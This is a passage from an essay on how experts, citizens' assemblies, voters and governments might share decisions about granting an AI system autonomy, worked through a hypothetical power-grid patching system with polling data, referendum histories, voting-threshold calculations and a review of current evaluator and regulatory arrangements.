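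People therefore allow less autonomy when more is at stake, as a sensible approving body would. Most would probably want an engineer to keep approving changes to the grid. But they may overestimate what the engineer adds, since a tired reviewer with a long queue can miss the same faults that the software misses.

Upper-income adults were also more likely than lower-income adults to expect AI to improve patients' health (55% compared with 25%). Both groups could be right about patients like themselves, for example if richer patients' doctors have more time to check the AI's work.

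### Experts and the public on the same questions

Several organizations have put the same questions to AI experts and the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, compare 4,260 AI researchers from around the world with British surveys. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers how governments should treat AI systems that have experiences of their own, if any ever exist. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its expert panel and members of the public for their general views.

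| Opinion | Experts | Public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years (2024) | 56% | 17% | Pew Research Center |
| The same (2026) | 57.5% | 42.0% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI will make people better at difficult decisions | 58.3% | 36.9% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
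| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% | Pew Research Center |
| Too little regulation is a bigger worry than too much | 56% | about 60% | Pew Research Center |
| Governments should immediately regulate AI that has experiences | 41% | 66% | *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* |

The rise in public optimism from 17% to 42% is probably not a real trend, because people who keep answering the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys may differ from Pew's respondents.

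Experts and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. O'Donovan and colleagues found that both groups most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the British public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers.

The experts' optimism may partly reflect their own circumstances. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and each group could be right about itself. Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. The samples may also be unrepresentative, since O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers and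 analyzed replies from about 4% of them.

Some of the disagreement between the public and experts concerns values. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts to rate possible developments in AI for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. When rating overall value, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much.

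Suppose both groups give a development 2 points for benefit and 5 for risk. With the public's weights, its overall value is 2 − 5/2 = −0.5. With the experts' weights, it is 2 − 5/3 ≈ 0.3. The groups would disagree about whether the development is good even though they agree about its risks and benefits. In the study, the experts also saw less risk and more benefit than the public, so better information might narrow the gap without closing it.

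### Can a poll measure competence?

AP-NORC's question about the speed of AI has no correct answer to look up. People might think AI is developing too fast because they expect a disaster, or because lawmakers are slow. We can rule out one explanation, that the public exaggerates how quickly AI is improving, because in the forecasting studies the public usually expected less progress than the experts.

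The question about truck drivers is a better measure of competence, because in 20 years we can count their jobs. Until then, a poll can show that the public and the experts disagree, but not which is right.

People also answer questions they know nothing about. George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked residents of Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. A poll on the grid request would probably collect many such opinions, although a pollster could get fewer by first asking whether people had heard of the request.

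Citizens can be ignorant of details and still be competent at some of what a democracy needs from them. *Rethinking Citizen Competence* (2025), an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, argues that three democratic values (reliability, accountability and inclusive equality) each require different competencies. It argues that recent research, mostly on Americans, significantly undercuts common worries about citizens, and recommends focusing more on improving the political system than on improving individual voters.

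In the grid case, a voter who cannot estimate a fault rate may still notice three blackouts in a winter and vote against the minister who allowed them. That would help keep the minister accountable, but it takes much less knowledge than judging the request itself. Evidence that voters can punish bad results is therefore weak evidence that they can judge the request.

### Data centers on the ballot

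On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. They favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that favored data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

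*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried about water, electricity, noise and the strain on local grids. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that few people said they knew a lot about data centers. Pew's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that opinion had worsened since January, although many people were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them.

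These votes were about what a town would accept nearby, not what AI systems may do. A resident knows better than any engineer how much noise she is willing to live with. But she could be wrong about whether a data center would raise her electricity bill, and if a ban stops construction, nobody will find out.

The result of 40 out of 41 is also less striking than it looks, because residents are more likely to put a measure on the ballot where many already object, and voters in different towns had followed the same national debate.

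An electorate can also be right often without being able to tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose 70 of 100 requests for AI autonomy are unsafe. Voters who refused them all would be right 70 times without showing any ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Voters who refused 55 of the unsafe requests and approved 25 of the safe ones would be right 80 times and would have shown some of that ability. An organizer therefore needs a record that includes approvals as well as refusals.

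Californians might have voted directly on whether to create an independent AI safety commission, but the initiative did not reach the November ballot (Ballotpedia, *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes two proposed initiatives on AI chatbots, one from the advocacy group Common Sense Media and one from OpenAI. Where citizens can propose laws this way, an AI company may write the measure that voters decide on.

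### Referendums on nuclear power and modified crops

Older referendums on technology are still hard to grade, even though their consequences have had time to appear. In 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Swedes chose among three options for nuclear power. Two of them would have let Sweden run up to 12 reactors before phasing them out, and together they won 58% of the vote. The third would have closed the existing six within ten years, and it won 39%. Nobody could vote to keep nuclear power permanently, so the result doesn't show that a majority opposed it. Parliament set a 2010 deadline for closing the reactors but later abandoned it, and Sweden still runs six reactors.

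Italy held referendums on nuclear power in 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster. The questions were narrow, such as whether the government could overrule a town that refused to host a plant, but politicians treated the large majorities as a rejection of nuclear power and closed the country's plants. In 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new plants.

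A disaster shortly before a vote gives millions of people the same vivid example, which makes it the kind of common cause that weakens the jury theorem. It is also evidence about risk, but Chernobyl was weaker evidence about Italian reactors than many voters may have thought, because the Soviet reactor had a more dangerous design.

Whether the Italians chose correctly depends on what they wanted. Coal and oil cause far more deaths than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution. If voters wanted to minimize deaths, closing the plants was probably a mistake, at least while Italy burned coal and oil instead. It may not have been a mistake if they wanted above all to avoid having to evacuate a region for decades.

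Swiss voters have made finer distinctions, and have not refused every risky technology. In 1990 they approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants and, on the same day, refused to close the existing ones. In 1998 two-thirds rejected an initiative that would have banned genetically modified animals and the release of modified organisms, but in 2005 nearly 56% approved a five-year moratorium on growing modified crops. The government sends each voter a booklet with arguments on both sides, which may help, although we cannot tell how many people read it.

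The moratorium on crops gave scientists time to investigate, and in 2012 a national research program reported finding no harm to health or the environment from the modified plants. The voters may still have been right in 2005, because waiting for evidence can be sensible even if the evidence is reassuring. But parliament kept extending the moratorium after the report. If the grid's approving body delays a decision for a year to see more tests, it should say in advance what results would lead it to approve.

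### What changes when people deliberate

Fishkin, a political scientist, developed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think if they had time and good information. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a few days. The participants talk in small groups with moderators, question experts who disagree, and then answer the same survey again.

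In the first such poll, in 1994, about 300 British participants discussed crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. In the late 1990s, Texas electricity companies held eight deliberative polls, and the average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52% to 84%.

South Korea used a similar method for a decision closer to the grid request. Moon Jae-in had campaigned for president on a promise to stop building two nuclear reactors, but in 2017 his government asked a group of citizens whether to continue. In a survey of about 20,000 people, 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop and 36% were unsure. The organizers drew participants from those willing to attend, and 471 completed a month of study and meetings. At the end, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors, and the government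 did so. Yet 53% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run.

The Korean participants also did better on a factual quiz by the end. That is an improvement, but it doesn't mean that any changes in their opinions were improvements too. We do not yet know whether finishing the reactors was the right decision, and on questions such as paying for renewable power, there may be no correct answer.

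An organizer could test an assembly's members directly by showing them old cases without revealing the outcomes. Suppose engineers describe 20 past changes to grid software, ten of which later caused serious faults. Before any briefing, the members might flag five of the harmful changes and five of the harmless ones, which is no better than guessing. If they flagged eight harmful changes and two harmless ones after the briefing, they would have become better at telling the two apart. If they flagged all 20, the briefing would have made them more afraid without improving their ability to spot the harmful changes.

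The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had a broader task. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot met over seven weekends to find fair ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They made 149 proposals. Giraudet and colleagues (2022), who observed the meetings, found that the organizers and experts contributed a great deal but did not take away the members' freedom to choose. The members largely agreed with one another by the end, but the convention did not win significant support from the wider public.

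### AI companies' experiments with public input

AI companies have tried several ways of consulting the public. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, describes three programs:

- **Meta's Community Forums.** In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality in small online groups, which Meta organized with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Two later forums, each with more than 1,000 people, covered questions about AI chatbots, such as how long a company should keep users' data.
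- **Anthropic's publicly sourced constitution.** In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the result.
- **OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI.** In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to develop ways of asking the public how AI should behave.

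Of these exercises, only Anthropic's built a model from the public's answers and compared it with another. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting model showed less social bias on some tests than a model trained on the company's own rules, and it did about as well on language and mathematics. Landemore concludes that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. That conclusion is fair, but less biased answers from a chatbot are not evidence that the public can judge whether an AI system is safe to work alone.

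The Odyssean Institute, which is developing its own method of public deliberation, thinks the participants knew too little about the task. It cites statements such as "AI should be more convenient", which would give a developer little guidance. It also objects that the constitution shaped only part of the model's training.

DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* calls such experiments useful building blocks but objects that the companies set the agenda, that the public's input is only advisory, and that some projects exclude people who know little about AI. It would be odd to exclude them when choosing members of the public for the grid request, since people who have never used a chatbot also depend on electricity.

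Landemore, who advised OpenAI's program, says the program never came close to using the company's reach. OpenAI returned to the idea in 2025, when it compared the views of about 1,000 people with its written rules for its models and changed some of the rules. Anthropic has not repeated its experiment for the document that now guides Claude. According to Landemore, a small team wrote the version published in January 2026, with help from Claude and a few outside experts.

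None of the three programs let the public decide whether to release a system or give it more autonomy. A grid developer following their example could ask households how its software should explain a power cut without asking whether the software should change the relays unsupervised. In 2025, Stanford's lab organized a forum on AI agents, which is closer to the question of autonomy, but worked with companies that build or use agents, including Meta.

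### Who attends, what they hear and who listens

Organizers can influence an assembly by choosing its question and witnesses, but they do not always get the answer they want. In the Korean case, the participants voted against the president's promise. Supporters and opponents of the reactors had both contributed to the briefing materials. Having both sides contribute would also help with the grid request, although an organizer could still mislead the members by leaving out an option, as the Swedish ballot did.

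People who agree to attend an assembly may differ from those who decline. The political scientist Christopher Achen raises this problem in a symposium, introduced by Mansbridge, on Landemore's book *Open Democracy*. Suppose an organizer invites 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 distrust AI and 4,000 like it. If 1% of the first group and 2% of the second accept, the assembly will have 60 skeptics and 80 enthusiasts. Matching members to the population by age and region might not correct this. The Korean organizers also matched people by their initial opinion of the reactors. That would correct the numbers here, but skeptics who accept may still differ from skeptics who decline.

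Discussion can also make groups more extreme. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together small groups in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss subjects such as climate change. The liberal groups mostly became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. But these groups were largely like-minded, whereas deliberative polls mix people with different views and give them moderators and balanced information. Luskin and colleagues (2022) examined 21 deliberative polls and found little sign that groups routinely became more extreme or that privileged members dominated them. An assembly on AI should therefore spread AI enthusiasts across its discussion groups.

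Governments often ignore inconvenient recommendations. President Macron had promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", but he rejected three at once, and his government weakened others. In 2021 the convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Giving assemblies binding power would solve this problem, but Ethan Leib notes in the symposium that it is unclear what could replace the voters' power to remove people who decide badly.

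### Mass democracy or a third kind of body?

Deliberative polls support mass voting only indirectly, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that ordinary people can govern. Their participants changed their minds after days of reading and discussion, and referendum voters go through nothing similar. If anything, large changes of opinion suggest that the wider public's views might also change with better information, which is a reason to be cautious about its present views.

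Citizens' assemblies are not evidence for epistocracy either, because participants gain most of their knowledge from the process. They are therefore a third kind of body, which combines a cross-section of the public with some of the preparation we expect from experts.

Oregon has tried to share some of that preparation with other voters. Since 2010, small panels of voters have studied selected ballot measures for several days and written a page of findings, which the state mails to every household with the official voters' pamphlet. In studies of these panels, people who read the findings knew more about the measures. A page about the grid request could correct a widespread mistake, such as the belief that 1,000 clean trials prove the system safe, but if the panel were wrong, the page would mislead many voters in the same way.

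It is less clear whether an assembly could replace elected bodies. The philosopher Joshua Cohen points out in the symposium that Landemore's examples, including those in France and Iceland, all worked with the authorization of elected institutions and might have worked differently without it. Daniela Cammack, another contributor, adds that a lottery doesn't let most citizens choose whether to take part. In an open vote, those who stay at home have had the chance to object. The evidence so far gives a legislature good reason to ask an assembly about the grid request, but it doesn't show what would happen if the assembly had the final say.

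## Set the threshold for saying yes

Whichever body has the final say on the grid request, somebody must decide how sure that body has to be before it approves. Under simple majority rule, six of 11 votes are enough to approve or refuse. That treats the two mistakes alike, which makes sense only if they are about equally harmful. A wrong refusal would leave the grid with slow patches for longer, but a wrong approval could black out a region.

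### How small must the chance of failure be?

Suppose autonomy brings a benefit B if the system works and a loss H if it fails, both compared with refusing. If the chance of failure is q, approval is worth (1 − q) × B − q × H on average, and refusal is worth nothing. Approval is therefore better when

q < B / (B + H).

If H equals B, the threshold is a 50% chance of failure, so the body should approve whenever the system is more likely to work than to fail. If H is 99 times B, the threshold is a 1% chance of failure.

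Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a weight for the patient's values. A patient who considers the side effects twice as bad should want the disease to be twice as probable before accepting treatment.

The formula also gives the thresholds at which Ana and Ben would change their votes. For Ana, B is 80,000 person-days and H is 4.92 million (the 5 million lost in a northern blackout, less the 80,000 still saved), so her threshold is 1.6%. Ben's is half that, 0.8%, because he counts the north's losses double.

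In the formula, q is a question of fact, but B and H combine facts with value judgments such as Ben's. Relying on averages is also a value judgment, since a society might reasonably give up some average benefit to avoid a disaster it could not recover from.

The formula fails if someone treats a loss as infinitely bad. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would then dominate a risk assessment. The threshold would fall to zero, and the body could never approve anything with such a risk. But refusing might also carry a tiny chance of catastrophe, for example if attackers exploited the unpatched grid, and the formula could not compare the two risks.

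Some industries set numerical limits instead of calculating B and H for each request. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear guidance treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A fixed limit still implies a judgment about how harm compares with benefit. Someone who accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure is acting as if failure were 9,999 times as bad as success is good.

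### Requiring more than a majority

A body that fears wrong approvals more than wrong refusals can require extra votes for yes. Criminal law offers a precedent, which *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* connects with Blackstone's maxim that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. For 11 experts who judge independently with a competence of 0.8, different quotas have these effects:

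| Yes votes required | Unsafe system approved | Safe system refused |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 8 | 0.02% | 16% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 38% |
| 11 | 0.000002% | 91% |

Requiring nine votes instead of six makes wrong approvals about 600 times rarer, but the panel then refuses more than a third of safe systems.

The acceptable chance of failure determines which quota is best. Suppose the experts initially think autonomy is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each yes vote multiplies the odds of safety by 4 (0.8/0.2) and each no vote divides them by 4. A seven-to-four vote therefore makes the odds 64 to 1, and an eight-to-three vote makes them 1,024 to 1. If H is 99 times B, the odds must be better than 99 to 1, so the body should require eight votes. Requiring nine would make sense only if H were more than 1,024 times B.

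A shared error removes most of this protection. Suppose 5% of unsafe systems produce misleading test results, and each expert who relies on those results has an 80% chance of voting yes. With a quota of nine, the panel would approve 3.1% of unsafe systems instead of 0.002%. A simple majority would approve 6%. The higher quota would therefore only halve wrong approvals, and the panel would still refuse 38% of safe systems.

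No quota could then meet the 1% threshold. For every 100 safe systems that received a unanimous yes, five unsafe ones would too, so even a unanimous yes would leave a 4.8% chance that the system was unsafe. The body would need better tests, as it would when judges share the same evidence, a problem that adding judges can't fix.

Unanimity can even be a warning. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, is associated with a rule that acquitted a defendant if the judges voted unanimously to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* defends this rule for courts that an outsider may have captured. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the developer has captured the grid panel and that all 11 members will vote yes regardless of the evidence. If the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the vote, a unanimous yes leaves a 16% chance that it is unsafe. A vote of ten to one in favor leaves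 almost no chance, because a captured panel would have voted unanimously. But a developer who knew about the rule could arrange for one member to vote no.

### When unanimity backfires

These calculations assume that experts vote according to their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a unanimity rule can give them a reason not to. In their model, all jurors want the right verdict but vote tactically, like the engineer who considered only a five-to-five split.

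If approval of the grid request requires all 11 votes, an expert's vote matters only when the other ten vote yes. Suppose she has seen a sign of danger. If the others vote on their own evidence, their ten signs of safety outweigh her one sign of danger, so she should vote yes. But if everyone reasons this way, they all vote yes whatever they have seen, and she can no longer treat their votes as evidence of safety. In the model's equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, experts who see danger sometimes vote yes.

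If H is 99 times B and systems are equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, they would do so about 35% of the time. The panel would approve 0.03% of unsafe systems and refuse 79% of safe ones. A quota of eight would approve fewer unsafe systems and refuse fewer safe ones, and it would give no expert a reason to vote against her evidence. Her vote would matter only if the other ten split seven to three in favor of approval, and approval would then be justified only if her own evidence pointed to safety.

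Adding members can make a unanimity rule worse. If the two errors are equally bad, a panel of three voting in equilibrium would approve 8% of unsafe systems, and a panel of 11 would approve 14%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant does not shrink to zero even in very large juries.

This result requires experts who have private evidence, have not shared it before voting, make independent errors and weigh the two mistakes equally. They must also work out what their colleagues' votes would imply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real voters may be unable or unwilling to do this, and discussion before the vote can make strategic voting less likely. An approving body should therefore have its experts pool their evidence before they vote. A preference for voting honestly protects a panel less than a large electorate,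 because each vote on an 11-member panel is much more likely to decide the result.

### Requiring two bodies to agree

A legislature could require approval from both an expert panel and a second body, such as a citizens' assembly. Suppose the panel approves 5% of unsafe systems and the assembly 20%. If their errors are independent, both approve only 1% of unsafe systems (0.05 × 0.2). If the assembly approves every unsafe system that the panel approves, both approve 5%, the same as with the panel alone.

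Like Brennan's veto council, the rule increases wrong refusals. If the panel refuses 10% of safe systems, the assembly refuses 20%, and their errors are independent, at least one of them refuses a safe system 28% of the time. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the figure is 20%, still twice the panel's own rate.

If the two bodies make independent errors, adding the second reduces wrong approvals by 4 percentage points and increases wrong refusals by 18 points. When safe and unsafe requests are equally common, this is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If the bodies share all their errors, adding the second is never worthwhile. The organizers should therefore give the two bodies different evidence, or at least different witnesses, before adding the second vote.

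### Grants that nobody can take back

The threshold B/(B + H) compares saying yes now with never saying yes, but the body can also wait. Suppose a permanent grant would last ten years and bring a benefit of 1 a year if the system is safe, or a loss of 99 a year if it is not. With a 0.5% chance that the system is unsafe, the grant meets the 1% threshold and is worth 5 on average (0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 990).

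Suppose a year of supervised work would expose 90% of unsafe systems and clear every safe one. Waiting that year leaves only nine years of autonomy, but it is worth about 8.5 (0.995 × 9 − 0.0005 × 891). A permanent grant now can therefore be better than refusal but worse than waiting.

If the body can revoke the grant, it can accept more risk. Suppose it grants autonomy for a year at a time, and a year of real use reveals any danger. An unsafe system would then cause a loss of 99 once instead of ten times, while a safe one would bring the full benefit of 10. If real use were the only way to learn whether the system is safe, approval would be worthwhile up to a 9% chance of failure.

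Economists disagree about how fast to adopt a technology that may be dangerous, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's harms over time, no matter how few people use it. They conclude that adoption should be gradual when it may be irreversible, and that the sectors with the greatest potential for harm should wait longest. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that some harms appear only in real use. In his model, this favors faster adoption if people can reverse it. If they cannot, an optimistic regulator should slow down, but a pessimistic one might allow limited use to learn about the harms.

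Both assumptions fit parts of the grid request. Engineers can find many software faults on a simulated grid without giving the system any autonomy. But they may not learn how operators will behave once they stop checking its work until that happens. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* bases the case for a pause on learning during it, so a delay is worth little if nobody uses it to investigate.

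A legislature can revoke the system's permission in a day, but it cannot undo harm already done, such as deaths in a blackout. Permission can also become harder to withdraw. If the operator dismisses its reviewers after two good years, nobody may be left to check 10,000 changes a year. The body could require the operator to keep enough engineers and to run the grid without the system for a week every few months.

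### Trial periods and expiry dates

A trial is a third option between yes and no. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, advised doctors to order a test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Doctors should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold and treat without testing if it is above the upper one.

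The same method works for the grid. Let B be 1 and H be 99, and suppose a trial catches 90% of unsafe systems, wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and costs 0.1 in delay and damage. If q is the chance that the system is unsafe, the average values are:

- immediate approval: 1 − 100q
- a trial, followed by approval if the system passes: 0.8 − 10.8q
- refusal: 0

The body should approve immediately if q is below about 0.2%, refuse if it is above 7.4%, and run a trial in between. At 3%, for example, the single 1% threshold would have led it to refuse a system worth testing.

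A trial also helps when nobody can estimate q precisely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes robust decision making, a method that tests each option against many plausible futures, though its value for frontier AI is largely untested. Suppose q could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. Immediate approval is worth 0.9 at the low end and −4 at the high end, while the trial is worth 0.8 and 0.3. The trial is slightly worse than approval in the best case but avoids a large expected loss in the worst.

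*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies' decisions to adopt AI, distinguishes a pilot from waiting. A company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how the technology works in its own organization. For the grid, a pilot might cover 40 substations and let the AI make only changes that operators can reverse within a minute. It should last through a winter, because a summer pilot could not reveal a fault that occurs only in extreme cold.

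If the pilot goes well, the body could expand it in steps. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who knows less than the developer and cares more about harm. It proves that the regulator can get the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A developer who has seen private signs of danger can still go more slowly than the cap allows. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, which would be difficult if the developer could quietly widen the system's permissions in a software update.

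If permission expires, the developer must win approval again, and critics don't need to win a vote to revoke it. But each renewal vote is another chance to wrongly refuse a safe system. If renewal requires eight votes from the 11 experts each year, and their errors are independent each time, a safe system has a 58% chance of losing its permission within five renewals.

The quota can fall as evidence accumulates. If a good record has lowered the system's chance of being unsafe to 5% before the experts vote, seven votes are enough to meet the 1% threshold. At that quota, a safe system's chance of losing permission within five renewals falls to 23%. The body should not lower the quota if the developer has replaced the model, because the old model's record may be weak evidence about the new one.

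### What delay costs

By Ana's figures, attackers would cause an average loss of 80,000 person-days of power during a year-long trial, so the trial must prevent enough harm to justify that loss. Acemoglu and Lensman find that short delays matter less when a technology is improving quickly, because most of its benefits lie in the future. That argument is weaker for security patches, because a better system next year cannot prevent attacks that happen before then.

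A developer can usually apply again after a refusal, which turns some wrong refusals into delays but also gives unsafe systems more chances to be approved. If two bodies together wrongly approve an unsafe system 1% of the time, and their errors are independent across attempts, the system has nearly a 10% chance of approval within ten attempts. The bodies could require new evidence or a material change to the system before considering another application, and count the earlier refusals as evidence when they vote.

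## Divide the authority between experts and the public

AI companies now make most approval decisions themselves, so an organizer who wants experts and the public to share these decisions has to start from that arrangement.

### Who decides now

Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improve. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's assurance that no security incident prompted the delay.

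These decisions rest on the expertise of Anthropic's staff and have no democratic mandate. Other experts would have decided differently. Amodei thinks the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", but Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

Amodei also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may advance. He wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with him on both points but calls even the best practice Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".

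Outside evaluators are the main check on the companies so far. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give these evaluators the kind of access employees have. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as self-regulation and reports that President Trump called it "morally binding".

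Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists expertise and independence as requirements, so evaluators should not own shares in the company. Sizov (2026), of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can require them to remove some information, such as customer data.

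Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight.

Access inside a company is still valuable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face hack arose long before outsiders usually test a model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this work, but the argument is sound.

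Secrecy is harder to overcome. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot judge whether it supports the conclusions. At OpenAI, four outside assessors signed agreements in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman had pledged. The evaluators at both companies have expertise but no public mandate.

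The US government has a stronger claim to a mandate but has used its power erratically. An executive order in June created a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and stated that it did not require licenses. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls that decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. OpenAI then limited the release of its next model at the government's request and released it broadly only after the administration agreed.

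The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), also by Conner and published in the legal publication Lawfare in October, makes a similar case and notes that the administration still had not published the framework. Just Security adds that a binding scheme would need a basis in statute.

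This system has some democratic basis because voters elected the president who controls it. But Congress has not approved it, voters cannot read the rules and so cannot judge them, and outsiders cannot check whether the criteria reflect expertise. The Center for American Progress, which opposes many of the administration's policies, points out that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

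The European Union's AI Act has the clearest democratic mandate, since the elected European Parliament and the member states' governments passed it. It treats AI safety components in the electricity supply as high-risk, so it would probably cover a system that changes relay settings. But its preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so a permission limited to security patches might fall outside these rules. The developer of a high-risk grid system would mostly check its own compliance, using technical standards that experts write. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for grid systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

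### Four ways to share the decision

In the simplest division, the public or its representatives set a limit and experts test whether a system meets it. The weakness is that someone must decide how to measure this. If the law allows one serious fault per 10,000 changes, engineers could pass a system with four by classifying three as minor. Developers can also design around a fixed measure. Tech Policy Press makes this objection to rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, because developers can stay below the threshold or improve a model cheaply after training. A public body should therefore define "serious" itself and review the definition regularly.

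Experts could instead propose a plan that the public can veto. This protects people against proposals they find worse than the present arrangement, but it lets the experts decide which plan people vote on. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed how much power this gives whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the typical voter wants the AI system to run 100 substations and dislikes a plan more the further it is from 100. If a veto would leave the system running none, she will accept a plan for 199, because 199 is closer to 100 than zero is. Experts who favor more autonomy could get nearly twice what she wants without misleading her. If the public body could amend the plan, the experts would lose most of this power, but someone would then have to test the amended plan.

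A citizens' assembly that reviews approvals afterwards would cause no delay, which matters when attackers are already exploiting a security flaw. But it cannot undo a blackout, and it may judge a reasonable decision harshly because the outcome was bad. It would also learn little about requests that were wrongly refused. Secrecy is a particular problem. If Anthropic will not let METR publish its most informative evidence, a grid developer is unlikely to show such evidence to 100 members of the public. A few members could get security clearance and inspect it for the rest, but a developer could win over five people more easily than 100.

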